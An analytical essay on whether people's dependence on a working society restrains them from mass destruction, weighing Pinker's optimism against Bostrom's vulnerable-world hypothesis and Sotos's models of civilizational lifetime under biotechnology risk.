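# Does Depending on a Functioning World Keep People from Destroying It?

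## What the argument says and what it would have to show

Most people depend on a working society for food, income and safety, as do nearly all the people they care about, so they have strong reasons not to wreck it. The dependence argument concludes that most people will therefore not cause large-scale destruction, which makes everyone safer. It comes up mostly in debates about technologies, engineered diseases above all, that could let one person or a small group kill on a scale that used to take an army. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, gave a short version in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article on whether artificial intelligence makes biological attacks easier. Manheim thinks the rarity of terrorism is what needs explaining, and that part of the reason is that most people are "busy" and don't want to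 do it.

The same reasoning applies to an everyday case. A tenant in a block of flats hates the landlord and the neighbours, and could easily burn the building down. The tenant doesn't do it because they live there.

That explanation doesn't require the tenant to be nice. The dependence argument is about self-interest, which people have long used to explain good behaviour where they did not expect much kindness. Montesquieu used it to explain the behaviour of rulers in *The Spirit of Laws* (1748). Medieval kings had tortured Jewish lenders to get their money, until the lenders began to use letters of exchange, paper claims that put their wealth out of a king's reach. Violence no longer got princes the money, and they had to govern with more moderation. In Montesquieu's account, their passions still "prompt them to be wicked", but it is now in their interest to behave well.

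Kindness towards strangers seems less reliable than self-interest. Adam Smith, in a passage that Lapham's Quarterly reprints, imagined a European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man expresses some humane sentiments, speculates a little about the effect on trade, and sleeps soundly, though the prospect of losing his little finger tomorrow would have kept him awake all night. People often stop quoting there. *China, Loss of a Finger, and What Smith Really Wrote* (2007), a blog post on Smith's legacy, adds what follows, where an imagined impartial spectator, roughly the man's conscience, leads him to think and act entirely differently. So Smith believed that something besides self-interest restrains people. The example also shows the risk of relying on self-interest alone, since the man can sleep through a disaster that happens as far away as China.

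### Three claims in one

The argument bundles together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Most people do not want mass destruction.
2. They do not want it because they benefit from the world as it is.
3. Society can rely on this as a safeguard.

Hardly anyone disputes the argument's opening claim, but that claim doesn't establish the rest. People might refrain from mass destruction for reasons unrelated to their jobs and pensions. They might find it horrifying, or never think of it at all. *The Supply of Legal and Illegal Activity*, a paper by Block and Heineke on the economics of crime, opens with John Stuart Mill's remark that much of the security of person and property in modern nations comes from "manners and opinion rather than law". If manners and opinion also explain why people don't destroy civilization, then most people who lose everything still won't try to destroy it,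 and giving people more to lose won't make the world much safer. Testing whether benefit is the actual cause requires evidence of how people change when their circumstances do, which a survey showing that most people oppose mass destruction doesn't provide.

Whether we can rely on this motive as a safeguard is also a separate question. Even if nearly everyone refrains for exactly the reason given, a safeguard has to work on the people who would otherwise do the damage. In the block of flats, having forty-nine contented tenants does not protect the building from a fiftieth who would destroy it. How many exceptions a safeguard can tolerate depends on how much damage one person can do.

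### The comparison behind it

The reasoning becomes easier to check as a comparison of three quantities. Let W be the value that a person puts on the destruction, V what the person expects from the world continuing, and c the cost and risk of making the attempt. The person acts if

W > V + c

Suppose someone has a serious grudge against society, with W at 30 in arbitrary units, and the drawbacks of the attempt come to 10. This person has no work and few ties, and expects only 15 from the future, so V is 15. Since 30 is more than 15 + 10, the person acts. In the argument, dependence only raises V. If the same person also had a steady job worth 25 to them, a family worth 30 and some plans worth 10, V would be 80 and the right-hand side would be 90. That is far more than 30, so the person wouldn't act. The job alone would have been enough to prevent the attempt.

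The closest published theory is the economic theory of crime, which began with Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*. As Block and Heineke quote him, Becker proposed that some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because their basic motivation differs. But a burglar who succeeds still has a town to live in and mainly has to fear being caught by the police, while a person who succeeds in wrecking society loses V even if nobody catches them. That is why the argument can seem much stronger than ordinary deterrence.

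For most people W is zero or less, since they would regard the destruction as a horror, so they would not act even if V were zero. They do have a stake, meaning what they would lose if society stopped functioning, but it isn't what stops them. In this comparison, the stake makes a difference only for people who want the destruction enough to accept the burdens of an attempt, but not enough to give up their own future as well. Supporting the claim that people refrain because they benefit would require finding such people, and counting peaceful citizens does not identify them.

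So far the attempt has been certain to succeed. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability p, that the person pays c either way, and that a failed attempt leaves the world as it was. The condition becomes pW > pV + c, or

W > V + c/p

Difficulty now matters a great deal. The isolated person, with W at 30 and V at 15, will act only if the chance of success is better than two in three. At one in ten, the cost term alone is 100. The person with the job and family, with V at 80 and W at 30, would not act even if the cost term were zero and success were certain. While destruction is difficult, neither attacks anyone, so an observer can't tell them apart. Technology that makes destruction easy and reliable enough will lead the isolated person to act but not the other. The hard part for the argument is showing that people's stakes would hold them back when mass destruction is easy. Peaceful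 behaviour while it is difficult is only weak evidence of that.

The formula assumes that people respond to gains and losses in roughly this way, even if they don't do the sums. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, a report based on interviews with experienced biosecurity professionals, concludes that people who want to cause harm still follow "a cost-benefit logic", and tend to choose bombs and guns over germs because bombs and guns are cheaper and easier to control. This is decent support for the c in the formula, but it concerns the choice of weapon, and someone can choose a weapon sensibly for a plan that ruins their own life. The argument can also become circular, because after any attack one can say that W must have been very large. The comparison explains something only when there is independent evidence about V, such as whether the person had work, a family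 or a home.

### Whom it cannot restrain

Some people have a V near zero because they expect nothing from the future or have stopped weighing it. RUSI's *The Logic of Suicide Terrorism* examines how choosing one's own destruction could be self-interested, and observes that many young people who throw away their lives clearly do not treat the value of life as a major consideration. Threatening such people with the loss of society adds very little to the right-hand side.

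Others have plenty to lose, but their W is far larger. If the person with the job and family came to believe that destroying society was a sacred duty, and W rose from 30 to 500, a V of 80 would matter little. Berman and Laitin begin *Hard Targets*, a study of who chooses suicide attacks, by asking what an attacker would have to believe to be rational, given that success means dying. The same question is useful for testing the dependence argument, because it moves attention from what people have to what they believe, which prosperity does not obviously change.

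The remaining gap concerns people who value the world highly but do not expect the harm to reach them. Strictly, the comparison should include only the part of V that the person expects to lose through the act. Someone with a future worth 80 who expects to sit out the disaster in safety, and to lose only 5, faces a total of 15 instead of 90. Much more commonly, the expected loss is small because the act adds only a little to a danger that everybody shares. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* describes a person who strongly opposes human extinction but still takes an action that contributes to the risk of it, because the person profits and most of the harm would fall on others. With a V of 80 and an act that raises the chance of ruin by one in a million, the expected personal loss is 0.00008, which almost any benefit would exceed. W here is the ordinary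 profit from the act, and the person need not want any destruction.

### Motive and ability

A deliberate catastrophe requires someone who both wants to destroy the world and is able to, and the dependence argument concerns only the wanting. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, a paper on who might cause human extinction or permanent decline, describes this pairing as a coupling of agent and tool. An agent is anything that can choose its own actions, and a tool is any technology that someone could use to achieve their ends. Torres points out that engineered pandemics, for example, require someone to engineer them.

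Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, makes the same point with a thought experiment about two worlds. World A has many different weapons that could destroy everything, and virtually every citizen has access to them. World B has only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. Anyone who considers only the weapons will prefer World B. Torres then adds that peaceniks live in World A and psychopaths live in World B, which makes World A preferable.

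The dependence argument can be read as a reason to think that real people are like the inhabitants of World A. That may be roughly right and still not be enough, because Torres's populations are uniform and real ones are mixed. If a single psychopath were added to World A, that person would very probably have access to the weapons, since nearly everyone there does, and the good nature of the others would do nothing to prevent their use.

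To see how the two conditions combine, suppose that one person in a million has the motive and one in a million has the ability. In a population of 8 billion, that is 8,000 people in each group. If motive and ability are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.008, so there is probably nobody. If the ability spreads to one person in a thousand, the expected number rises to 8, even though nobody's wishes have changed and nobody depends on society any less. But motive and ability may well be related. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people with the necessary skill tend to have "a lot to lose".

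*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) warns against treating knowledge as the only barrier to catastrophic terrorism, since ability also depends on materials and organization. It lists desire as a barrier too, and argues that terrorists with close ties to a local population have to worry about alienating the people who supply their recruits, resources and legitimacy. This dependence can give a group a stake even when its individual members are willing to die.

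The argument barely applies to accidents, because a stake in the world gives people a reason to be careful but can't rule out mistakes. Torres imagines a planet of 10 billion people on which 500 have access to a doomsday button, each with a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent, even if all 500 love their lives.

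### How much destruction

"Mass destruction" can mean anything from a bomb in a station to human extinction, and the argument is stronger for some of these than for others. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) sets a useful threshold, "civilizational devastation", which it defines as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than 50 percent lasting over ten years. Today, 15 percent of the population is about 1.2 billion people, which as a share of humanity is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish Flu. In the Great Depression, world output fell by an estimated 15 percent or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

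Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know what would be bad enough to justify drastic preventive measures. The choice also matters for the argument from dependence. Torres argues that to cause extinction on purpose, an agent would have to be both suicidal and omnicidal, meaning that they also want every other human dead. Very few people meet that description, and nobody who understood the plan could expect to be spared. But if an attack would kill 15 percent of humanity, the attacker might quite reasonably expect to be among the survivors. The lower threshold therefore includes potential attackers whom the argument would confidently rule out if the threshold were extinction. It is also far above anything that terrorists have done. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 were insignificantly small by the standards of Bostrom's paper, so the record of past attackers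 can only suggest how people would behave with far greater means.

Writers on the subject take three broad positions. One is that dependence protects us, because the people able to do great harm nearly always have too much to lose. Another is that a tiny unrestrained minority, Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", is enough to cause disaster whatever the majority wants. The third is that the majority is also part of the danger, because people who depend on the world still help to damage it. They disagree about how many people want mass destruction, whether having something to lose holds people back, what past attackers were like, and whether AI gives destructive ability to people with little to lose.

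## The case that dependence protects us

The best-known defence of this position is a chapter in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book on human progress by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker is answering the common worry that technology keeps giving each person more power, so sooner or later one person will be able to destroy everything, and somebody will. He thinks the danger depends on how many such people there are. In a passage that Stafforini excerpts, Pinker starts with the people who want to cause mayhem or mass murder. He then narrows them to those who could make an effective biological or cyber weapon, those whose plans would work, and finally those whose success would end civilization rather than cause a disaster "after which life goes on".

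Pinker judges how many people want to commit mass murder by looking at violence that takes little skill. He cites a calculation that a disciplined sniper or serial killer could murder hundreds of people and get away with it. Almost anyone can drive a car into a crowd or tamper with food in a supermarket. If many people wanted to kill strangers, attacks like these could happen many times a day in every city, but Pinker says they happen somewhere in the world every few years. Mass shootings in the United States are more frequent than that, but people still commit far fewer attacks than they could.

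This is better evidence than the absence of engineered plagues, because peaceful behaviour means little when destruction is difficult, and driving into a crowd is easy. But a car kills dozens of people at most, which would achieve almost nothing for someone who wants humanity gone. Such a person could live quietly for decades and never appear in Pinker's count. We also can't tell from the count whether people refrain because of what they would lose or because they find murder repellent.

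Pinker guesses that brilliant terrorists are even rarer than multiplying the share of terrorists by the share of brilliant people would suggest, because a mind that enjoys senseless mayhem is probably not a very good one. If people with the motive are ten times less likely to have the ability, the expected number with both in the earlier example falls from 8 to 0.8.

In a newspaper essay adapted from the book, Pinker accepts that some threats of catastrophe are real and asks people to treat them as problems to solve. He also thinks forecasters tend to exaggerate, and mentions that the political scientist John Mueller has collected more than seventy failed predictions of disaster.

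### The bet with Martin Rees

In 2017 Pinker also bet $400 on his view, with the money to go to charity. He bet against Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who had predicted on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By "bioerror" Rees meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two men wrote together, explains what happened next.

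Covid-19 easily passed a million casualties. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees agreed at once that the evidence wasn't good enough, and postponed the decision.

Ridley (2024), a science writer and a friend of both men, expected the wrong one to win. In 2022, Ridley reports, Rees and Pinker had agreed that Rees would win if two public health agencies from a list of eleven stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. They took this test from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which resolved as "No", so Pinker won. He had told Ridley shortly before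 that he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, so he won while thinking that Rees was probably right about the facts. In *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, Pinker (2024) accepted that winning did not settle the scientific question.

The bet is an awkward test of the dependence argument because it covers both terror and error. If the virus did leak from a laboratory, the people responsible had jobs, families and no wish to hurt anybody, and the argument never gave much reason to expect that dependence would prevent their mistakes. Only the terror half of the bet tests the argument, and the record on terror favours Pinker, since nobody is known to have killed or injured a million people with a germ on purpose.

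The record is short, though. If the true risk of such an attack were 2 percent a year, the chance of getting through the eighteen years from 2003 to 2020 without one would be 0.98¹⁸, or about 70 percent, so we should expect a clean record even then. Over a century, the same yearly risk would give about an 87 percent chance of at least one attack. The technology is also changing. *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, a 2018 reply to Pinker's book, argues that the small role of biological weapons since their prohibition in 1972 is no guide to an unprecedented threat. It cites a Canadian team that had recently built the extinct horsepox virus from scratch for $100,000.

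The case for dependence therefore needs reasons to expect that people will still refrain from destroying the world when they have better tools, since the fact that they haven't destroyed it so far isn't enough.

### Groups that want something

Most violent groups have aims they can reach only if the world keeps functioning. A separatist movement wants a state, which requires land, people, taxes and neighbours willing to recognize the border. A revolutionary party wants a country to govern. Even a group that kills for publicity, which Pinker takes to be the usual purpose of terrorism, needs an audience and working news media.

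This is a stronger restraint than fear of punishment. A separatist leader who could devastate civilization with no risk of arrest would still have no reason to do it, because the devastation would destroy the thing the movement is fighting for. W, the value such a group puts on the destruction, is negative however much it hates its enemies. The restraint also works on people who are willing to die, since even a suicide bomber usually expects his people or his cause to outlive him.

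The argument that dependence protects us doesn't cover groups that want collapse or expect to rule what is left. Pinker's side has to argue that these groups are rare and mostly not very capable.

### Weapons that come back

A contagious disease can infect a group's supporters as well as its enemies, and the leaders who release it can't call it back once they see where it is spreading. Suppose a group with 50,000 supporters releases a germ that infects 30 percent of the population and kills 10 percent of those infected. If it spreads evenly, it kills 3 percent of everybody, including 1,500 of the group's own supporters. It will probably kill more of them if they are poorer than average and have worse hospitals.

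Rees argues that governments, and even terrorist groups with specific aims, will always hesitate to release biological weapons because nobody can predict where and how far the germs will spread. Pinker, who disagrees with Rees about a good deal, uses the same point to explain why nearly every country was willing to renounce these weapons in 1972. Public revulsion drove the ban, but generals gave up little by accepting it, since the weapons were as likely to infect their own soldiers as the enemy's.

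The argument works only while a weapon's effects would probably reach the attacker's own side. Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so an attacker can use it without much fear of starting an epidemic at home. An attacker who had secretly vaccinated his own side would have less to fear even from a contagious germ. Someone who has no side isn't held back at all. Rees and Pinker's own nightmare is a "deranged loner with biotech expertise" who thinks there are too many people in the world and doesn't care who catches the disease.

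*A Policymakers Guide*, a publication on bioterrorism from the National Defense University Press, gives much less reason to hope that weapons will go unused. It reports no example of an effective weapon that has gone unused, apart from the dum-dum bullet. The two views can be reconciled, because a weapon that kills your own supporters isn't effective for most purposes, and both views would predict that people won't use it. But this means that the weapon's crudeness is part of what has protected us. If someone learned to aim it, that protection would disappear, even though people would have as much to lose as before.

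### Helpers who can refuse

Pinker takes another part of his case from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly argues that the more powerful a technology is, the more people it takes to turn it into a weapon, and that the more people a project involves, the more chances society has to stop it. Each helper has a life outside the project, and any of them may refuse, lose their nerve, talk to a spouse or go to the police.

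The arithmetic can be very reassuring. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would willingly take part in mass murder, which is surely too high. If a plan needs five people, chosen at random, the probability that all five are willing is (1/1,000)⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. If all 8 billion people on Earth were divided into random teams of five, the expected number of all-willing teams would be 0.0000016.

Something similar holds for a weapon that several people control together. If any three of five key-holders can fire it, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to, the chance that at least three are willing is about 10 × (1/1,000)³, or 10⁻⁸, because there are ten ways to choose the three. With a single key-holder, the chance would be 10⁻³, which is 100,000 times as high.

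The obvious objection is that groups select their members rather than drawing them at random. If one person in 1,000 is willing, there are 8 million willing people in the world, and they read the same books and go to the same meetings. If a leader can find recruits who are each willing with a probability of 0.9, the probability that all five are willing is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, rather than 10⁻¹⁵. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists in this way.

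Recruiting is risky, however, because anyone who refuses may report the founder, and this risk restores some of the protection. If a founder needs four helpers and one stranger in 1,000 is willing, he will have to ask about 4,000 people. Even if only one in 100 of those who refuse reports him, he can expect about 40 reports and has almost no chance of avoiding them all. If he instead recruits inside a movement where one member in five is willing, he needs about 20 conversations, 16 of which end in refusal. At the same reporting rate, the chance that nobody reports him is 0.99¹⁶, or 85 percent. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether willing people are scattered through the population or have already found each other.

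Even a group that chooses its members well is more likely to be exposed as it grows. If each member has a 5 percent chance of giving the plan away, through conscience or carelessness, a team of five has a 77 percent chance of keeping its secret and a team of fifty has an 8 percent chance. I think this part of Kelly's argument holds up best, as long as the work really takes fifty people and AI can't do most of their jobs.

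The objection about recruitment weakens the key-holder figure less than the figure for conspiracies, because the institution that owns the weapon picks the key-holders and can screen out anyone who worries it. The weak point of the key-holder figure is the assumption that the five people decide independently. If the same false warning reaches all five, or they all trust the same commander, the chance that three agree may be close to the chance that one does.

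### Experts with something to lose

Dario Amodei's remark that people with the necessary skill tend to have "a lot to lose" can mean two things. The first is that expertise gives people more to lose. A virologist in her forties has a salary, a laboratory, a reputation and probably a family, and an attack would end all of it. The second is that training filters out people who expect nothing from the future, because they are unlikely to finish ten years or more of boring, badly paid work for a distant reward. On either reading, the most skilled people should have an unusually high V.

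That is plausible, but the argument is about averages, and the people at issue are exceptions by definition. It also depends on skill remaining slow to acquire. And it isn't clear that the experts who hold back do so because of their own stake in a functioning world. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Ted Taylor, perhaps the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee there was a way to make a crude bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. Taylor explained that he couldn't think about what would happen to people without getting very upset, and he didn't mention his career.

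Experts can also have a career incentive to do dangerous research. Nielsen, a scientist, admits he is very tempted to prove that some easy and immensely destructive technique exists, because the puzzle is so interesting, though he thinks scientists should resist. An expert who publishes such a proof may gain in reputation, even though he would be horrified if anyone used the technique.

Mirror life is the best recent example of experts turning down a puzzle of this kind. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

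Nobody has made mirror bacteria, but creating them was a long-term goal of several laboratories, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay that appeared in December 2024 alongside the warning signed by 38 prominent scientists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that several of the leading scientists who now say mirror bacteria should not be created had previously tried to create them. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that one immunologist, Dr Perrin, complained that the discussion had neglected how well the immune system and existing drugs might cope.

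The response so far has been real but fairly weak. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that participants at a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless later research gave convincing evidence that the risks would not be severe. The conference was held in the spirit of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where molecular biologists agreed on limits to gene-splicing experiments. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and called for a worldwide moratorium as a precaution. The British research funder UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, and Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told The Biologist he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed.

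Vogel's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes an October 2025 meeting in Washington where scientists, ethicists and congressional staff discussed the problem. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board, quoted in Science Focus, concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that falling costs could allow a wider range of people to attempt it. A conference statement, a committee's recommendation and an advisory board's finding can influence funders and journals, but none of them binds a laboratory that wants to go ahead.

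These scientists may have held back out of self-interest or for ethical reasons. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist at Yale and a co-author of the report on the risks, told AAI that everyone needed to agree on how to proceed because mirror bacteria "could be devastating for the entire world" if they accidentally got out of control. He would be in danger too, so his reason fits either explanation. A purely selfish scientist would want every laboratory to stop, since any of them could start an outbreak that killed him, but he could leave the campaigning to others and be just as safe. Some scientists nevertheless used their time and reputations to persuade their colleagues, which suggests that ethics played a part, although signing such a warning can also bring them credit.

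The scientists who gave up mirror life also sacrificed little. The Carnegie Endowment says that, by most accounts, mirror bacteria have few potential benefits, and *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes a minor subfield that would need a decade to succeed even with an enormous effort. In influenza research, by contrast, two groups, one Dutch and one American, made the H5N1 bird flu virus both more virulent and more transmissible in 2011, and defended the work as a way to prepare vaccines before nature produced something similar. The American government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. Flu researchers can catch flu like anyone else, so they had much the same personal stake in avoiding a pandemic as the mirror-life scientists, but they thought there was more to gain by carrying on.

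Nielsen would rather have safety rest on self-interest as well as altruism, and mirror life looks like a case where both favored holding back and experts gave up little by doing so. It is fairly good evidence that experts will avoid a project that could kill them and offers little in return. It is much weaker evidence about experts who want to do harm, because Medzhitov feared an accident that none of the signers wanted.

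## The case that a tiny minority is enough

Bostrom, a philosopher who was at Oxford when he published his paper on the vulnerable world, can accept almost everything in the case for dependence, including the claim that it restrains nearly everyone. He is concerned about the few people it doesn't restrain. If anyone can devastate civilization, a single person who wants to is enough, even if no one else does.

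### Easy nukes

Bostrom illustrates the point by asking what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had required only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, arranged in the right way. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in September 1933, after he was annoyed by a newspaper report in which Lord Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Physicists later learned that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

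In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard would have wanted to keep the method secret. But he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If he convinced President Roosevelt to close every physics department in the country, the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would find the method anyway. Governments could try to confiscate the ingredients, but they could not remove all the glass and metal in the world. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just wanted to "see what would happen" would destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, harsh policing, with informers and on-the-spot executions, holds what remains together. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means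 to build another bomb.

Nuclear bombs are hard to make, so the story isn't a forecast. But nobody chose that, and the next destructive technology could be easy to make. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is roughly that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

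The world is more or less in that condition now. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that over 99 percent of people strongly oppose, and no world authority can reliably solve global problems. People also have a wide variety of motives, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

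With an easy and reliable weapon, the cost term in the earlier comparison falls almost to zero, and everyone whose W is greater than their V acts. Punishment can raise that term again, but Bostrom thinks deterrence would be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator.

### One person in a million

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, or more than 8,000 people worldwide. Even at exactly one in a million, a city of a million would have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one such person, and a country of 5 million would have a 99 percent chance. He bases the estimate on the variety of human character and circumstance, not on a survey or count. He argues that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it out of hatred,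 revenge, delusion or curiosity.

How much harm these people could do depends on the technology. Bostrom calls it a Type-1 vulnerability when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that these people would very probably devastate civilization with it. A less destructive technology can still qualify if it is very easy to use. If anyone could build a hydrogen bomb at home, hundreds of people could each destroy a city without knowing of each other, even though one person would struggle to deliver bombs to hundreds of cities.

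A weapon that is hard to make can also end civilization if it is destructive enough. In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks most cities might well survive in that world, though a rich terrorist organization would be much more dangerous than it is now. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same sort of team needs a year to make a germ that can kill billions from a single release point. Civilization could survive several of the bombs but not one release of the germ, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years in the second scenario.

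He supports this by pointing out that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and would probably have used them. But a group that wants to bomb an enemy's city may not want to release a germ that would kill billions of people, including its own supporters. An extortionist needs survivors who can pay him, and someone who hates one country may care about another. Such people belong to the residual for bombing a city but not for releasing a germ that deadly. Bostrom himself makes a similar allowance when he writes that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons than are willing to hack computers.

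Bostrom's figure of one in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, is for those who would destroy a city. If only one in a thousand of them would also release a plague on everybody, that leaves eight. So dependence still matters in Bostrom's argument, because the worse the weapon, the more its user stands to lose. Eight people are still too many if all of them can make the germ, but a group of eight is much less likely than a group of 8,000 to include someone who can.

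### How long civilization would last

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, has turned this reasoning into a formula. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018), he uses it to estimate how long any civilization with advanced biology is likely to last, which might help to explain why nobody has heard from aliens. In the formula, E is the number of capable actors, who can be individuals, groups or states, and P is the probability that any one of them ends civilization in a given year.

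One capable actor leaves civilization standing for a year with probability 1 − P. If there are E of them and they act independently, the probability that none of them ends it is (1 − P) multiplied by itself E times, or (1 − P)ᴱ. To last y years, civilization has to pass the same test y times, so the chance of survival is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The median survival time is the y at which this chance has fallen to one half. Taking logarithms gives Ey × ln(1 − P) = ln(1/2). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, and therefore

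median ≈ ln 2/(EP) ≈ 0.7/(EP)

Doubling either the number of capable actors or the probability for each of them halves the time.

To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical and biological papers, for work on "genetic techniques" published from 2008 to 2015. After he removed letters, news and similar items, 585,004 papers remained, with about 1.56 million different author names. Roughly 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more papers, and he uses this group as a stand-in for the people who could exploit some future method of making a civilization-ending germ.

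Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, then supposes that each of the 180,000 has a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating such a germ, so EP is 0.18. The chance of disaster in any one year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^180,000, or about 16 percent, and the median survival time is about 3.9 years. For a median of 1,000 years, P would have to be about one in 260 million. The paper also tries other values of E, including 3,000 and 30,000 molecular biologists who know how to create the germ. It also considers the 2,755 people and families with at least $1 billion, in case creating the germ depends more on money than on knowledge.

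| Capable actors (E) | Yearly risk if P is one in a million | Median survival | P needed for a 1,000-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,755 | 0.3% | 251 years | 1 in 4 million |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 231 years | 1 in 4.3 million |
| 30,000 | 3% | 23 years | 1 in 43 million |
| 180,000 | 16% | 3.9 years | 1 in 260 million |

A long median can be misleading. With 10,000 capable actors and a P of one in 10 million, the median is almost 700 years, but the chance of disaster in the first ten years is 1 percent. The medians also assume that E stays constant. If the number of biologists in the table grew from 3,000 by 2 percent a year, their median would drop from 231 years to about 86.

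Sotos was simplifying a model that Cooper published in 2013. Cooper gave each of 10 billion people a one-in-10-million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population, and let the population grow by 2 percent a year. By Sotos's account, humanity lasted 8,000 years on average before fewer than 4,000 people were left. Civilization would still collapse almost at once, because those starting numbers imply about 1,000 attacks in the first year. The survivors would last a long time mainly because so few people were left to launch attacks.

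### How much of this to believe

Sotos's algebra is sound, but the four-year median depends on his inputs, and the weakest of these is the value of E. He says a capable actor must have the "full stack", meaning the ability both to obtain the weapon and to deliver enough of it. By that standard he counts only two capable actors for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although many more people know roughly how a bomb works. A geneticist who has written five papers on inherited disease has not shown a comparable ability. Sotos accepts that far fewer than 180,000 people engineer organisms. That figure is better understood as the number of people who might become capable actors if the work became much easier.

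The value of P is a guess. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low for people who know how to collapse civilization, but he has no data on such people, and there may not be any yet. His 2018 paper also defines P to include every cause, from hatred and mental illness to incompetence, so dependence on a functioning world could lower only part of it.

The weapon in the model never fails. If only one attempt in a hundred worked, the median in the main example would rise from 3.9 to 385 years, and the failures would warn governments. Sotos leaves out how near misses affect people's behavior. Bostrom thinks several spectacular warning shots would probably create strong support for drastic prevention, though he also expects the first successful attack to give other people the idea.

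Such copying would break the assumption that people act independently. Suppose the same number of attacks came in groups of three, with the first attacker in each group inspiring the other two. Civilization can end only once, so only the first attack in each group would matter, and the yearly risk would fall from 16 percent to about 6 percent. Needing a team would also lower the risk. If the germ takes five people to make, E is the number of teams that could form, and each team would face the full difficulty of recruiting strangers for mass murder.

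Defences enter the model only by lowering E, and the 180,000 figure includes no reduction for them. Sotos expects defence to lag behind attack. A germ can spread widely before there is a vaccine, and an attacker needs only one method, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. These are good reasons to doubt that defences will be perfect, but imperfect defences can still help, since even a late vaccine may keep an outbreak from ending civilization.

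### When people differ

Sotos gives everyone the same P, which is unrealistic. He says that any variation around the same average would make survival less likely, so his results are the best case. This is true if P varies between people and the group's average is known. Suppose that in the main example all the danger came from one person with an 18 percent chance per year, and the other 179,999 were harmless. The average P would still be one in a million, but the median would fall from about 3.9 years to 3.5. The effect is small unless somebody is close to certain to act. When Sotos gives one of the 2,755 billionaires a 15 percent yearly chance, the median falls from 251 years to 4.2, but this also raises the average P greatly.

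If everyone has the same P but we don't know its value, the uncertainty has the opposite effect. Suppose P is equally likely to be 0.1 in a million or 1.9 in a million, which averages one in a million. If P were known to be exactly one in a million, the chance of lasting twenty years would be about 3 percent. With the uncertainty, the chance is 70 percent if P is the lower number and almost zero if it is the higher, which averages to 35 percent. Since nobody knows P, Sotos's results are not a best case. Accounting for the uncertainty raises the estimated chance of long survival above what a single middling guess would give, although there is also a serious chance that the danger is worse than that guess.

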